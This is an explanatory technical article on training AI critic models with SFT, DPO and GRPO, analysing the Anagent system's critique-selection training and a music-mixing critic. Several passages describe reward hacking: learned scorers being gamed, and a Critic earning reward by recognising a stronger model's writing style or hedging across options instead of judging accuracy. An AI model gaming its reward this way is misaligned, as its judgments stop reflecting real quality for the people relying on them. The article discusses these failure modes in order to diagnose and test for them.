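# Training AI critics by preference against a stronger critic, and filtering critiques by whether they improve the output

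## What an AI critic is and how one is trained

An AI critic is a language model that describes in ordinary prose what is wrong with another model's output and suggests changes. The model that wrote the output, called the actor, then writes a new version using those comments. Developers want critics because a score can rank two outputs but gives the actor little guidance. As Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a score can't show which aspect failed or what edit would help.

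AI critics in their present form are only a few years old. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, mainly to help human reviewers catch flaws they would otherwise miss. *Self-Refine* (2023) described a loop in which one model, with no extra training, writes a draft, critiques it and rewrites it until a stopping condition is met. Many later systems train a separate critic instead, which is difficult because almost nobody has a set of correct critiques to train against.

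(Reinforcement learning has another use for the word "critic": a network that estimates future reward. It comes up below only as a part that one training method does without.)

### Draft, critique, revision

Someone might ask a model to compare two systems using a table of test scores. System A scores 71.4 on short documents and 58.2 on long ones. System B scores 69.8 on short documents and 63.5 on long ones.

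| Step | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | $x$ | The table, with the request to compare the systems |
| Draft | $y_0$ | System A beats System B on short documents (71.4 to 69.8) and on long ones (68.2 to 63.5). |
| Critique | $c$ | System A's score on long documents is 58.2, not 68.2. System B is therefore ahead there. Correct the figure and the comparison. |
| Revision | $y_1$ | System A beats System B on short documents (71.4 to 69.8), but System B is ahead on long ones (63.5 to 58.2). |

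The critic writes only $c$, while the actor writes both $y_0$ and $y_1$. A critique can therefore affect the result only through the actor, which may ignore it, misread it, or find the mistake without its help on a second pass. Saunders and colleagues accounted for this last possibility by separating two tasks. In conditional refinement, the model improves an answer using a critique, and in direct refinement, it improves the answer without one. Crediting a critique with an improvement requires some idea of what direct refinement would have achieved.

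### Judging a draft and helping to fix it

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for two qualities in a critic, which can have either without the other. Discriminability is how well the critic tells good outputs from bad ones, and helpfulness is how much its feedback helps the actor improve them.

Suppose one critic responds to the draft above with "this paragraph contains an error" and to the corrected version with "this paragraph is correct". Both verdicts are right, but the first tells the actor only that something is wrong among four numbers and two comparisons, so the actor may well change the wrong one. Suppose another critic responds to every paragraph, good or bad, with "System A's long-document figure is wrong; the table has 58.2, so redo the comparison". This is the advice the actor needs for the faulty draft, but it is wrong for the corrected version, and an actor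 that follows instructions closely may rewrite a comparison that was fine.

False alarms can cancel real repairs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe revision with two probabilities: $p_{cc}$, that a correct output stays correct, and $p_{cw}$, that a wrong output becomes correct. If a share $p$ of the drafts starts out correct, the share after one round is

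$$p\,p_{cc} + (1-p)\,p_{cw}.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are correct. A critic whose advice repairs 15 of the 40 wrong drafts has $p_{cw} = 0.375$. But if its false alarms also spoil 15 of the 60 correct drafts, the number of correct drafts is still 60, the same as with a critic that approves everything.

### Three ways to train a critic

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest. Developers collect examples of a task, a draft and a good critique, then adjust the model to make the example critique more probable:

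$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(c \mid x, y_0)\right]$$

Here $\pi(c \mid x, y_0)$ is the probability that the critic assigns to critique $c$. Saunders and colleagues had people write the examples, but a larger model can also write them. This method has two weaknesses for training critics. First, the log probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the one digit that makes a critique right has no more weight than any other token. Second, the training data contains no critiques marked as bad, so training doesn't specifically penalize critiques that are fluent and plausible but wrong.

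A preference pair holds two critiques of the same draft, a preferred one $c^+$ and a rejected one $c^-$, so the training data includes a bad example as well as a good one. The older way to use such pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each text a score $r$, so that the modelled chance of $c^+$ being preferred to $c^-$ is $\sigma(r(c^+) - r(c^-))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then use reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that score higher, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the critic close to a frozen starting copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

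Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, collapses the two stages into one. The best possible model under the penalty has a known form: multiply the frozen copy's probability of each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving that for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both critiques in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels in the subtraction, and the critic's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model:

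$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c^+ \mid x,y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid x,y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi(c^- \mid x,y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid x,y_0)}\right]\right)\right]$$

At the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the inner bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred critique by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket becomes 5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls by about a quarter, because DPO puts most weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it also falls if both critiques become less likely, provided the rejected one's log probability drops more. Each pair records which critique is better, but not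 by how much.

The frozen copy is often called the "reference model". It is different from a reference critic, the stronger model that in some recipes writes the preferred critiques, while a weaker baseline critic writes the rejected ones.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works from scores instead of ready-made pairs. The critic samples a group of $G$ critiques of one draft, each critique receives a reward $r_i$, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the others less so. The size of each push is the advantage:

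$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second large network (the other kind of critic) to estimate the baseline, while GRPO uses the group's average. GRPO's full objective also limits the size of each update and, like the two-stage method, penalizes drift from a frozen copy of the model.

Grouping suits critics well because, when the reward comes from the revision, every critique in a group concerns the same draft and goes to the same actor. An easy task or a capable actor therefore can't make one critique score higher than another, though luck still can if the actor revises only once per critique. Suppose two of eight critiques lead to a correct revision and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two rewarded critiques each get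 an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $G$ is the group size. With a 5 percent success rate and groups of eight, this happens in about two groups in three. A critic that rarely helps therefore has little to learn from, which is one reason to run SFT first. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*, use that order for every component of their system, including the critic.

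Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it weights questions unequally according to their difficulty, and the variant Dr. GRPO drops it. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one success in eight has 44 percent of the influence of an evenly split group without the division, and 66 percent with it. The division is also a concern for critics when the rewards are grades from another model. Grades of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 yield the same advantages as grades of 1, 1, 1 and 10, so a 0.1-point difference that may be noise counts as much as a 9-point difference.

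GRPO can also use preference pairs directly, through a task called preference selection. The model reads both options and picks the better one, and a program can check the choice against the pair's label. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model this way on pairs of answers to questions about images. The same can be done with pairs of critiques, but this trains the critic to recognize the preferred critique, whereas DPO changes how likely the critic is to write it. We can't tell from the formulas whether practice at recognizing good critiques also makes the critic better at writing them.

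### Tasks with and without an answer key

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when a definitive ground truth can settle whether an output is correct, as with a mathematical solution or executable code. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such tasks with a checking function instead of a learned reward model. A critic's reward is easy to define on these tasks. For code, the actor revises its program using the critique, and the critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes the unit tests.

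An essay or a research report has no such function, so developers use substitutes. They can measure how closely the output resembles an expert-written reference text, or they can use a judge model, a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two. Guo and colleagues evaluate their system's output both ways.

Neither a count of shared words nor a judge model is a safe way to score a draft. Sixteen of the eighteen words and figures in the faulty draft about Systems A and B also occur in the corrected version, so a count of shared words would rate the draft highly even though half of what it claims is false. A judge model could catch the error, but only by reading the table correctly, which the actor failed to do. Learned scorers can also be exploited. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that output a bare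 score, with no reasoning, as prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing better work.

Some tasks fall between the two kinds. Aggarwal and colleagues place hard-to-verify tasks here, where a right answer exists but is something like an equation or a matrix that can be written in many equivalent forms, which rule-based checkers handle poorly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a judge that compares responses with a fixed reference when they can't be verified. The two-system comparison also falls in between, because a script could check its four figures but not whether it singled out the differences that matter to the reader.

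### Four choices

Recipes for training critics put these parts together in different ways, and most of the variation comes down to four choices.

People or a judge model can compare critiques and pick the preferred one. Developers can also skip the comparison and assume that a stronger model's critique is better than a weaker model's. This takes less work, but the assumption will sometimes be wrong.

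Developers also need to test whether the revision improved on the draft. They can use unit tests, similarity to a reference text, or a judge's preference between $y_0$ and $y_1$. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have the actor revise several times under each critique and count how often a judge prefers the result to the draft. Developers can use such a test as a revision filter, which discards critiques that fail it before training starts, or use its result as the reward.

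A critic can be rewarded for answering in the required format, picking the right response in preference selection, giving a correct verdict on the draft, or the quality of the revision its critique leads to (an outcome reward). Rewarding correct verdicts trains the critic to tell good drafts from bad ones (discriminability), and rewarding outcomes trains it to write critiques that improve the draft (helpfulness). *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both.

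The remaining choice is whether the critic is stronger or weaker than the actor. A stronger critic can find mistakes that the actor can't, but this raises the question of why the stronger model doesn't write the output itself. Xi and colleagues object to relying on stronger models even for the training data, because those models' annotations are expensive and hard to scale. A weaker critic costs less to run, and it is the only kind available when the actor is the most capable model. But it will miss more mistakes, and an actor that follows its advice faithfully will sometimes make a good draft worse.

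## Anagent: learning to choose a stronger model's critique

Anagent takes a table or figure, a request and some context, and writes the kind of analysis that scientists write about the tables and figures in their own papers. Guo and colleagues built it alongside AnaBench, a benchmark of 63,178 such tasks from papers in nine fields, including physics, economics and biomedicine. Every task has a gold analysis, which is the passage discussing that table or figure, copied word for word from the original paper. Guo and colleagues use these passages to score Anagent's output and to decide which critiques to train on.

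### The four agents

Anagent divides the work among four agents, each a language model that can also read images. The Planner breaks the request into subtasks. The Expert uses sixteen tools to search for papers, extract sections and run code, then summarizes what it found. The Solver, which is the actor here, writes the analysis. The Critic reads the Solver's draft, the task, the context and the plan, and writes feedback. In their tests, Guo and colleagues gave the Solver two turns and the Critic one, enough for a draft, a critique and one revision.

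The Critic's prompt asks for a grade from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, followed by written advice:

- Content accuracy: does the analysis report the values and trends correctly?
- Analytical completeness: does it draw the important conclusions that the data support?
- Format correctness: is it free of structural and typographical errors?
- Clarity and coherence: is it well organized and logical?
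- Reliability and faithfulness: does it avoid making things up?

Guo and colleagues use the same criteria, in almost the same words, to prompt a judge model that evaluates finished analyses. The faithfulness criterion is whether the draft contains information that the gold analysis never covers. This wording suits the judge better than the Critic, because the judge can compare the draft with the gold analysis. The Critic isn't shown the gold analysis, since it would give away the answer. It can check a draft against the table and the context, but it can only guess what the gold analysis covers.

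### Turning critiques into multiple-choice questions

Every agent, including the Critic, first learns to write analyses through SFT. Each agent then trains with GRPO on its own task. The Critic's task is preference selection, in which it reads critiques of a draft and picks the best.

1. The Solver writes an analysis.
2. A Qwen model with eight billion parameters critiques it. This is the baseline critic.
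3. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, critiques the same analysis. This is the reference critic.
4. The Solver revises the analysis using Gemini's critique, and a program scores the revision against the gold analysis.
5. If the scores have improved, Gemini's critique becomes the right answer and Qwen's critiques become the wrong ones. If they haven't, Guo and colleagues discard Gemini's critique.

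It's unclear which Qwen model wrote the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues name Qwen2-VL-8B when describing the Critic's data, but Qwen3-VL-8B when describing the Planner's, which they say they built the same way. Qwen2-VL-8B is probably a mistake, since it isn't among the eight models they evaluate. If it isn't a mistake, the baseline critic was an older model, and its critiques may have been easier to tell from Gemini's.

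The resulting dataset has 12,826 training questions and 1,673 test questions. About two thirds of the training questions concern figures, and the rest concern tables. Guo and colleagues sampled these subsets to save computing time, so we can't tell from their sizes how many of Gemini's critiques failed the filter. If most of them failed, the stronger model's critique would be a poor default choice, and if almost none did, the filter would hardly have changed the data. Guo and colleagues also don't report how many options a question has, or how often the trained Critic picks the right one on the test questions.

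The recipe treats Gemini as the stronger model, but Gemini isn't stronger by the measure that Guo and colleagues use. When each model works alone on AnaBench, Gemini-2.5-Flash averages 25.84, the lowest of the eight models, while Qwen3-VL-8B averages 27.44. Gemini may still be the better critic, since finding faults in a text is a different skill from writing one. But the filter relies on the same scores that put Gemini last, and it's odd to trust them for selecting critiques while calling Gemini the stronger model.

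### What counts as an improvement

The filter uses two scores, each the mean of three measures of similarity to the gold analysis. The lexical score, $S_{\text{LEX}}$, compares wording:

- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the longer text.
- BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the gold analysis, with a penalty for short outputs.
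- Word overlap divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together.

The semantic score, $S_{\text{SEM}}$, is meant to capture meaning better and uses three measures. One compares numerical representations of the whole texts. Another matches the texts token by token, using representations from SciBERT, a language model for scientific writing. The third, METEOR, matches single words but accepts synonyms and paraphrases.

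Guo and colleagues also compute an average score, $S_{\text{AVG}}$, over all six measures. A critique passes the filter only if all three scores rise:

$$\Delta S_{\text{LEX}} > 0, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{SEM}} > 0, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{AVG}} > 0.$$

The third condition is redundant. Each of the two component scores is a mean of three measures, so the mean of all six is halfway between them:

$$S_{\text{AVG}} = \frac{3S_{\text{LEX}} + 3S_{\text{SEM}}}{6} = \frac{S_{\text{LEX}} + S_{\text{SEM}}}{2}, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{AVG}} = \frac{\Delta S_{\text{LEX}} + \Delta S_{\text{SEM}}}{2}.$$

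If both changes on the right are positive, their average is too, so the filter has two conditions. Any rise is enough, however small. A tiny rise can easily be due to chance, and other systems reduce this problem by revising several times.

Here is an invented example. The draft's scores are close to what a small untrained model gets on AnaBench.

| Text | Lexical | Semantic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
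| Draft | 10.0 | 44.0 | 27.00 |
| Revision using Gemini's critique A | 11.5 | 46.0 | 28.75 |
| Revision using Gemini's critique B | 9.5 | 49.0 | 29.25 |
| Revision using Qwen's critique | 12.0 | 47.0 | 29.50 |

Critique A passes because it raises the lexical score by 1.5 and the semantic score by 2.0 over the draft. Critique B fails because it lowers the lexical score by 0.5, even though it raises the average of the two scores by 2.25 points, compared with 1.75 for A. Perhaps B led the Solver to make the right point in words that the paper's authors didn't use.

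The last row matters because Guo and colleagues don't make clear what the filter compares the revision with. Their description of the Critic's data mentions critiques that improve the Solver's analysis, which suggests a comparison with the unrevised draft. But they also say that they follow the Planner's filtering, which compares the result of using Gemini's plan with the result of using Qwen's. By analogy, the Critic's filter would compare the two revisions. The training code might settle this, but their public repository still didn't include it in April 2026.

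In the example, the two readings give different training data. If the filter compares revisions with the draft, critique A becomes the right answer and Qwen's critique a wrong one, even though Qwen's critique led to the better revision. Critique A fails if the filter compares revisions with each other, but this reading can let through a harmful critique. Suppose Gemini's critique lowers the draft's scores to 9.5 and 43.0, and Qwen's lowers them to 9.0 and 42.0. Gemini's critique would pass, and the Critic would learn to prefer advice that made the draft worse.

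On either reading, an improvement means that the text has become more like what the paper's authors wrote. This is often a sign of quality, since the authors knew what their table showed. But they also had limited space and a particular argument to make, so the scores may well fall if a critique leads the Solver to add a true and interesting observation that they left out.

Two of the outputs that Guo and colleagues print show how far similarity and quality can diverge. One, an analysis of a table of unfinished computations, quotes the table's percentages correctly but scores only 11.28, and Guo and colleagues class it as a failure of domain knowledge. The other, about a proof in topology, scores 72.41, almost twice the average of their best system, and they present it as an example of a good analysis. But after opening like a section of a mathematics paper, it breaks off mid-sentence and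 runs straight into the heading "Additional Information".

Guo and colleagues have evidence that the scores are meaningful. When they had GPT-4.1-mini judge 300 analyses from each system, it ranked the main versions of Anagent in much the same order as the scores did. But this supports the scores only as averages over hundreds of texts. The filter uses them to decide about one revision at a time, where a different phrase can change the result.

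### What the Critic can learn from choosing

Every right answer in the training data comes from Gemini and every wrong one from Qwen. Language models differ in the length, layout and phrasing of their answers. A Critic that learned to recognize Gemini's style could therefore answer every question correctly without looking at the draft.

The filter doesn't prevent this. Let $w$ be the writer of a critique and $u$ whether it improved the draft. In this data,

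$$P(\text{right} \mid w, u) = P(\text{right} \mid w),$$

which is 1 if the writer is Gemini and 0 if it is Qwen. Once the Critic can tell who wrote a critique, knowing whether it helped adds nothing. Suppose Gemini's critique improves 70 of 100 drafts. The filter removes the other 30, and always choosing Gemini gives 70 right answers out of 70. If only 20 had improved, the same rule would give 20 out of 20. The filter changes which of Gemini's critiques the Critic sees, but choosing Gemini is always correct.

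GRPO might make the shortcut hard to unlearn, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong provide no training signal about correctness. Guo and colleagues sample four answers per question, so a Critic that recognizes Gemini's style 95 percent of the time would produce such a group on about 81 percent of questions. Once the Critic had learned the shortcut, training would give it little signal to learn anything better.

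The Critic may still have learned more than style. The model can reason about the options before choosing, and training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to right answers. If Gemini's critiques are more accurate than Qwen's, checking the critiques against the table will often lead to the right answer, and training will reinforce the checking. A model that already has some ability to judge feedback may well start out this way. But the reward for a right answer is the same whether the model chooses by style or by accuracy.

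Two simple tests, neither requiring retraining, could help show whether the trained Critic relies on style rather than truth. Guo and colleagues could hide the table and the draft and ask the Critic to choose from the critiques alone. If it still picked Gemini's almost every time, it would not need to check whether a critique was true. This result would not be conclusive, because the Critic might be favoring specific critiques over vague ones, and specificity is a real virtue. They could also have a third model rewrite all the options in the same style and at the same length, without changing their claims. Any drop in accuracy would be a rough measure of how much the Critic had relied on style.

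A better fix is to change the wrong answers. Gemini's failed critiques, which Guo and colleagues discard, are the most useful material the procedure produces, because they look like the right answers but didn't help. If Guo and colleagues paired a Gemini critique that improved a draft with one that didn't, both would have the same style, and the Critic would have to learn from some other difference. Such pairs should be available, because the Critic's training follows the Planner's method, which collects several candidates from each model. They could also use a Qwen critique as the right answer when it leads to the better revision, instead of always treating Qwen's critiques as wrong.

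The Critic also doesn't practise writing critiques in either stage of training, although that is its job in use. It learns to write analyses in the first stage and to choose between critiques in the second. The draft about Systems A and B, for example, gave 68.2 where the table had 58.2. If this error is described in one of the options, the Critic only has to look up the figure and confirm it. To write that critique itself, it has to do the harder part, which is noticing the error among several correct numbers.

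Still, practice at choosing critiques might help the Critic write its own, since both checking another model's correction and writing feedback require reading the table carefully. An experiment could test this by keeping the Planner, Expert and Solver fixed and comparing a Critic trained with SFT alone to one that also had the selection training. If the revisions were equally good, the selection training would not have helped the Solver, however well the Critic did on its test questions.

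Guo and colleagues could also use the same critiques to train a Critic to write its own, with SFT on the critiques that passed or DPO on pairs of Gemini's and Qwen's critiques. The style problem would remain, since DPO could teach the Critic to sound like Gemini without teaching it to find the same problems. But the comparison would show whether selection is a better use of the data than these more direct methods.

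Another experiment would test the filter by training a second Critic on the same number of questions, but with Gemini's critiques chosen at random, whether or not they had helped. If the original Critic had learned only to recognize Gemini's critiques, the two should perform equally well, and making and scoring thousands of revisions would have been unnecessary. The benchmark is public as *AnaBench for Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026), so other researchers could build a similar set of questions and try this.

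### What the results say about the Critic

The best-known result concerns Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with four billion parameters. On its own, it has an average score of 26.76. With the same model in all four roles and one worked example in the prompt, Guo and colleagues report these scores:

| Version | Average score | Gain over the single model |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 26.76 | |
| Four agents, untrained | 29.38 | 9.79% |
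| Four agents, reinforcement learning only | 30.67 | 14.61% |
| Four agents, SFT only | 36.20 | 35.28% |
| Four agents, SFT and reinforcement learning | 38.03 | 42.12% |

Guo and colleagues trained all four agents, so the 42 percent gain isn't due to the Critic alone. Most of the gain comes with SFT, which teaches the agents to write analyses like those in published papers. With SFT alone, the lexical score more than doubles, from 9.53 to 20.05, while the semantic score rises by about a fifth, from 43.99 to 52.34. Much of this improvement could come from the Solver learning the style of scientific papers.

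Adding reinforcement learning raises the average from 36.20 to 38.03, or 1.83 points. This stage includes the Critic's selection training, but it also trains the other three agents separately. The Solver seems the most likely source of the gain, because its reward includes similarity to the gold analysis as measured with SciBERT, which is also one of the six measures in the final score. The Critic could affect the score only through its advice. Reinforcement learning also used eight GPUs, compared with one for SFT, and Guo and colleagues conclude that SFT is the more efficient choice for long analyses like these.

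Comparing Anagent with and without the Critic comes closer to answering the question. Guo and colleagues found that adding an untrained Critic can worsen results when all the agents are small models, which they attribute to poor reflection. More capable models didn't show the same effect. After training, the Critic identified the main faults more accurately and improved the overall result. They report the direction of these effects but not their size.

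Even this comparison does not test the selection training on its own. The trained Critic has been through SFT as well, which taught it much about what an analysis should contain and could alone have improved its advice. Removing the Critic also removes what prompts the Solver to make a second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from rewriting rather than the critique.

A separate experiment supports the finding about untrained critics. Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B critique and revise its own work for ten rounds without any training, and its score only went from 26.76 to 26.79. They also had it write ten analyses and used the gold text to pick the best one, which no real user could do, and the score was still only 27.03. A small model improves little on this task by trying again, with or without its own criticism.

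In another test, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the Planner, Expert and Critic and left four smaller models in place as the Solver. Scores rose by at least 10.68 percent. This suggests that a weaker actor can use a stronger model's help, but three roles again changed at once, so a better plan or better background information could account for much of the gain.

Human experts also rated Anagent higher than the single model. Guo and colleagues recruited three experts in each of six fields and had them rate analyses by Qwen3-VL-4B alongside the gold analyses. The single model's overall rating was 57.43 and Anagent's was 67.58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The experts agreed closely with one another. These ratings are better evidence of quality than similarity scores because people judged the texts.

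But the gold analyses got 93.78, so Anagent closed a little more than a quarter of the gap between the single model and the human authors. Its lowest score was for how well the analysis fits the request, where it got 37.42, up from 32.63, compared with 90.28 for the gold analyses. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the version of Anagent that the experts rated had been trained, and they didn't include one without a Critic. So the ratings are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they are little evidence of whether this way of training a critic works.

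### Preference pairs from a single writer

The music-mixing system in *Agentic Music Post-Production* (Koo, Koo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids several of these problems. An agent combines separately recorded instruments and vocals into a finished song by choosing audio effects, such as volume control and reverb, and setting their parameters. A critic then listens to the current mix and a reference recording and proposes corrections. The main measure of error is how much the sound differs from a professional mix of the same recordings, so similarity to human work is the standard here too.

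Koo and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. Perceptual advice describes what sounds wrong, such as a lifeless vocal. Tool-specific advice names the effect to change and the direction to change it. A planning model has to turn both kinds of advice into settings. Numerical corrections state the new settings, and a program applies them directly.

They first train their critic with SFT on critiques by a larger model that had seen both the wrong and the right settings. They keep a critique only if the repair it describes reduces the error by more than a set margin. This revision filter is like Anagent's, except that it rejects critiques that lead to only a negligible improvement.

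For the preference training, the critic writes eight critiques of the same element of the mix. Koo and colleagues apply each one to the same starting settings, produce the audio and measure the change in error. They pair the best critique with each of the two worst, provided the gap is large enough, and train on the pairs with DPO, using the worse critique as the rejected example. Both critiques in a pair come from the same model, so the critic can't learn to tell them apart by differences in style between models. DPO also trains the critic to write critiques, which is the task it will later perform.

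About 30 percent of the pairs come from false alarms, where an earlier component flagged something that didn't need fixing. These pairs are valuable because they teach the critic to do as little damage as possible when the mix is already fine. Anagent's questions include no obvious counterpart to these pairs, since every right answer is a critique that led to an improvement.

Without any refinement, the error was 2.17. The table gives the error after refinement with each kind of feedback, on 20 test clips.

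| Feedback | Corrections by an untrained critic that helped | Error, untrained critic | Error after SFT | Error after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 41.9% | 2.26 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| Tool-specific | 48.7% | 2.44 | 2.24 | 1.98 |
| Numerical | 52.2% | 2.18 | 1.91 | 1.75 |

The untrained critic did no better than chance. Between 42 and 52 percent of its corrections to the mix reduced the error, and on average they increased it. This agrees with what Guo and colleagues found for small untrained critics. Comparing the untrained critic with the trained one doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because Koo and colleagues used a different model for each.

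The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner because the same critic goes through both. Preference training reduced the error by 0.26 for tool-specific advice and by 0.16 for numerical corrections, but did not reduce it for perceptual advice. With only 20 clips, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. The result of a vague critique depends heavily on how the planning model interprets it, so a preference for one vague critique over another may mostly reflect that interpretation.

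Koo and colleagues also tried giving the planning model advice written with knowledge of the right settings. The error was 1.87 with perceptual advice and 1.78 with tool-specific advice, both slightly worse than the 1.75 that the trained critic reached with numbers. So putting the advice into words for another model lost some of the advantage of having the right settings. Anagent's Critic always gives its advice in words, which can be vague or specific, and its multiple-choice training doesn't directly reward it for being specific.

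## Rewards that combine correct format with a correct choice

What Anagent's selection training does reward is a right choice in the required format. Guo and colleagues add a format reward, $r_f$, to an accuracy reward, $r_a$, using weights that sum to one:

$$r_{\text{critic}} = \lambda_f\, r_f + \lambda_a\, r_a, \qquad \lambda_f + \lambda_a = 1$$

The format reward depends only on the structure of the answer. The accuracy reward compares the set of options that the Critic chose, $O$, with the set of right options, $O^*$:

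$$r_a = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } O = O^* \\[4pt] \dfrac{2PR}{P+R} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad P = \frac{|O \cap O^*|}{|O|}, \quad R = \frac{|O \cap O^*|}{|O^*|}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the chosen options that are right. Recall, $R$, is the share of the right options that the Critic chose. The fraction combining them is the F1 score, which is high only when both are high. If the Critic chooses only wrong options, the formula gives 0/0, which presumably counts as 0. The separate case for an exact match is redundant, because F1 is already 1 when the two sets are the same.

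Guo and colleagues don't report the weights, so the examples below assume values for them and for the number of options.

### A group of four answers

Suppose the Critic is given two critiques of the draft that gave System A 68.2 on long documents instead of the table's 58.2. Critique 1 points out this error and critique 2 only asks for more detail, so the right answer is critique 1. Suppose also that the format weight is 0.2, the accuracy weight is 0.8, and the Critic may choose more than one option. Guo and colleagues don't state this last rule explicitly, but the F1 score would have no purpose if every answer and every key contained only one option.

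Here is one possible group:

| Answer | Format | Accuracy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.29 |
| Critique 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.71 |
| Both critiques | 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | +0.62 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.21 |

The third answer has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. The mean reward is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.40, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes the first and third answers more likely, even though the third simply chooses every option, which takes no judgment.

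### The incentive to hedge

With two options and one right answer, choosing both always earns an accuracy reward of 0.67. If the Critic chooses only one, it earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so choosing one is better on average only if $p$ is above two-thirds. The format weight doesn't change this threshold, because the format reward is the same either way. A small model that does no better than chance averages 0.5 by choosing one option, so it earns more by choosing both.

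The problem remains with more options. If one option is right, choosing the two most likely options gives a higher expected reward than choosing only the most likely one whenever the second option's probability is more than half the first's. Suppose the Critic gives four critiques probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Choosing the most likely one earns 0.40 on average, and choosing the top two earns 0.47.

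Hedging could also be hard to unlearn, because the Critic learns nothing from a group in which all four answers choose both options.

The incentive to hedge by choosing both critiques is weaker for a Critic that has learned to recognize Gemini's style. If it identifies the Gemini critique 95 percent of the time, a single choice earns 0.95 on average, and hedging would earn less. A Critic that compares the critiques on their merits and is right 60 percent of the time does better by choosing both. The reward therefore favors recognizing Gemini's style over comparing the critiques on their merits when that comparison is uncertain.

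F1 makes more sense if a question can have several right answers, which is possible in Anagent because more than one of Gemini's critiques might pass the filter. A Critic that finds one of two right answers arguably deserves partial credit. For questions with a single right answer, requiring an exact match would remove the incentive to hedge by selecting extra options. Counting how many options the trained Critic selects would show whether it had learned to hedge.

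### How much weight to give format

The main reason for rewarding format is that a program has to find the Critic's choice before it can check it. The format reward also lets the Critic learn from a group in which no answer is right. If three answers choose the wrong critique and the fourth is unreadable, rewarding accuracy alone gives all four a reward of 0, and the Critic learns nothing from them. With a format reward, it learns to avoid unreadable answers.

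The choice of weight matters most in groups that mix good and bad formatting. These are the advantages for the same four answers under three different weights:

| Format weight | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Both | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.35 | −0.96 | +0.58 | −0.96 |
| 0.2 | +1.29 | −0.71 | +0.62 | −1.21 |
| 0.8 | +0.79 | +0.29 | +0.62 | −1.70 |

With no format reward, a wrong answer and an unreadable one get the same penalty. With a format weight of 0.8, the correctly formatted wrong answer gets a positive advantage, so training makes that wrong choice more likely. In this group, that happens at any weight above 0.625.

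The weight has no effect once every answer in a group is well formatted. All four answers then get the same format reward, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the accuracy weight. A poorly chosen weight therefore hurts training mainly in the early stages, or when the model often breaks the format.

Even a tiny format weight can have a large effect in a group with no right answer. In the example with three wrong choices and one unreadable answer, each wrong choice gets an advantage of +0.58 whether the weight is 0.2 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The resulting update teaches the format but also makes those wrong choices slightly more likely.

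### Training a judge also improves its answers

Wang and colleagues use a similar reward for LLaVA-Critic-R1, but give no partial credit:

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

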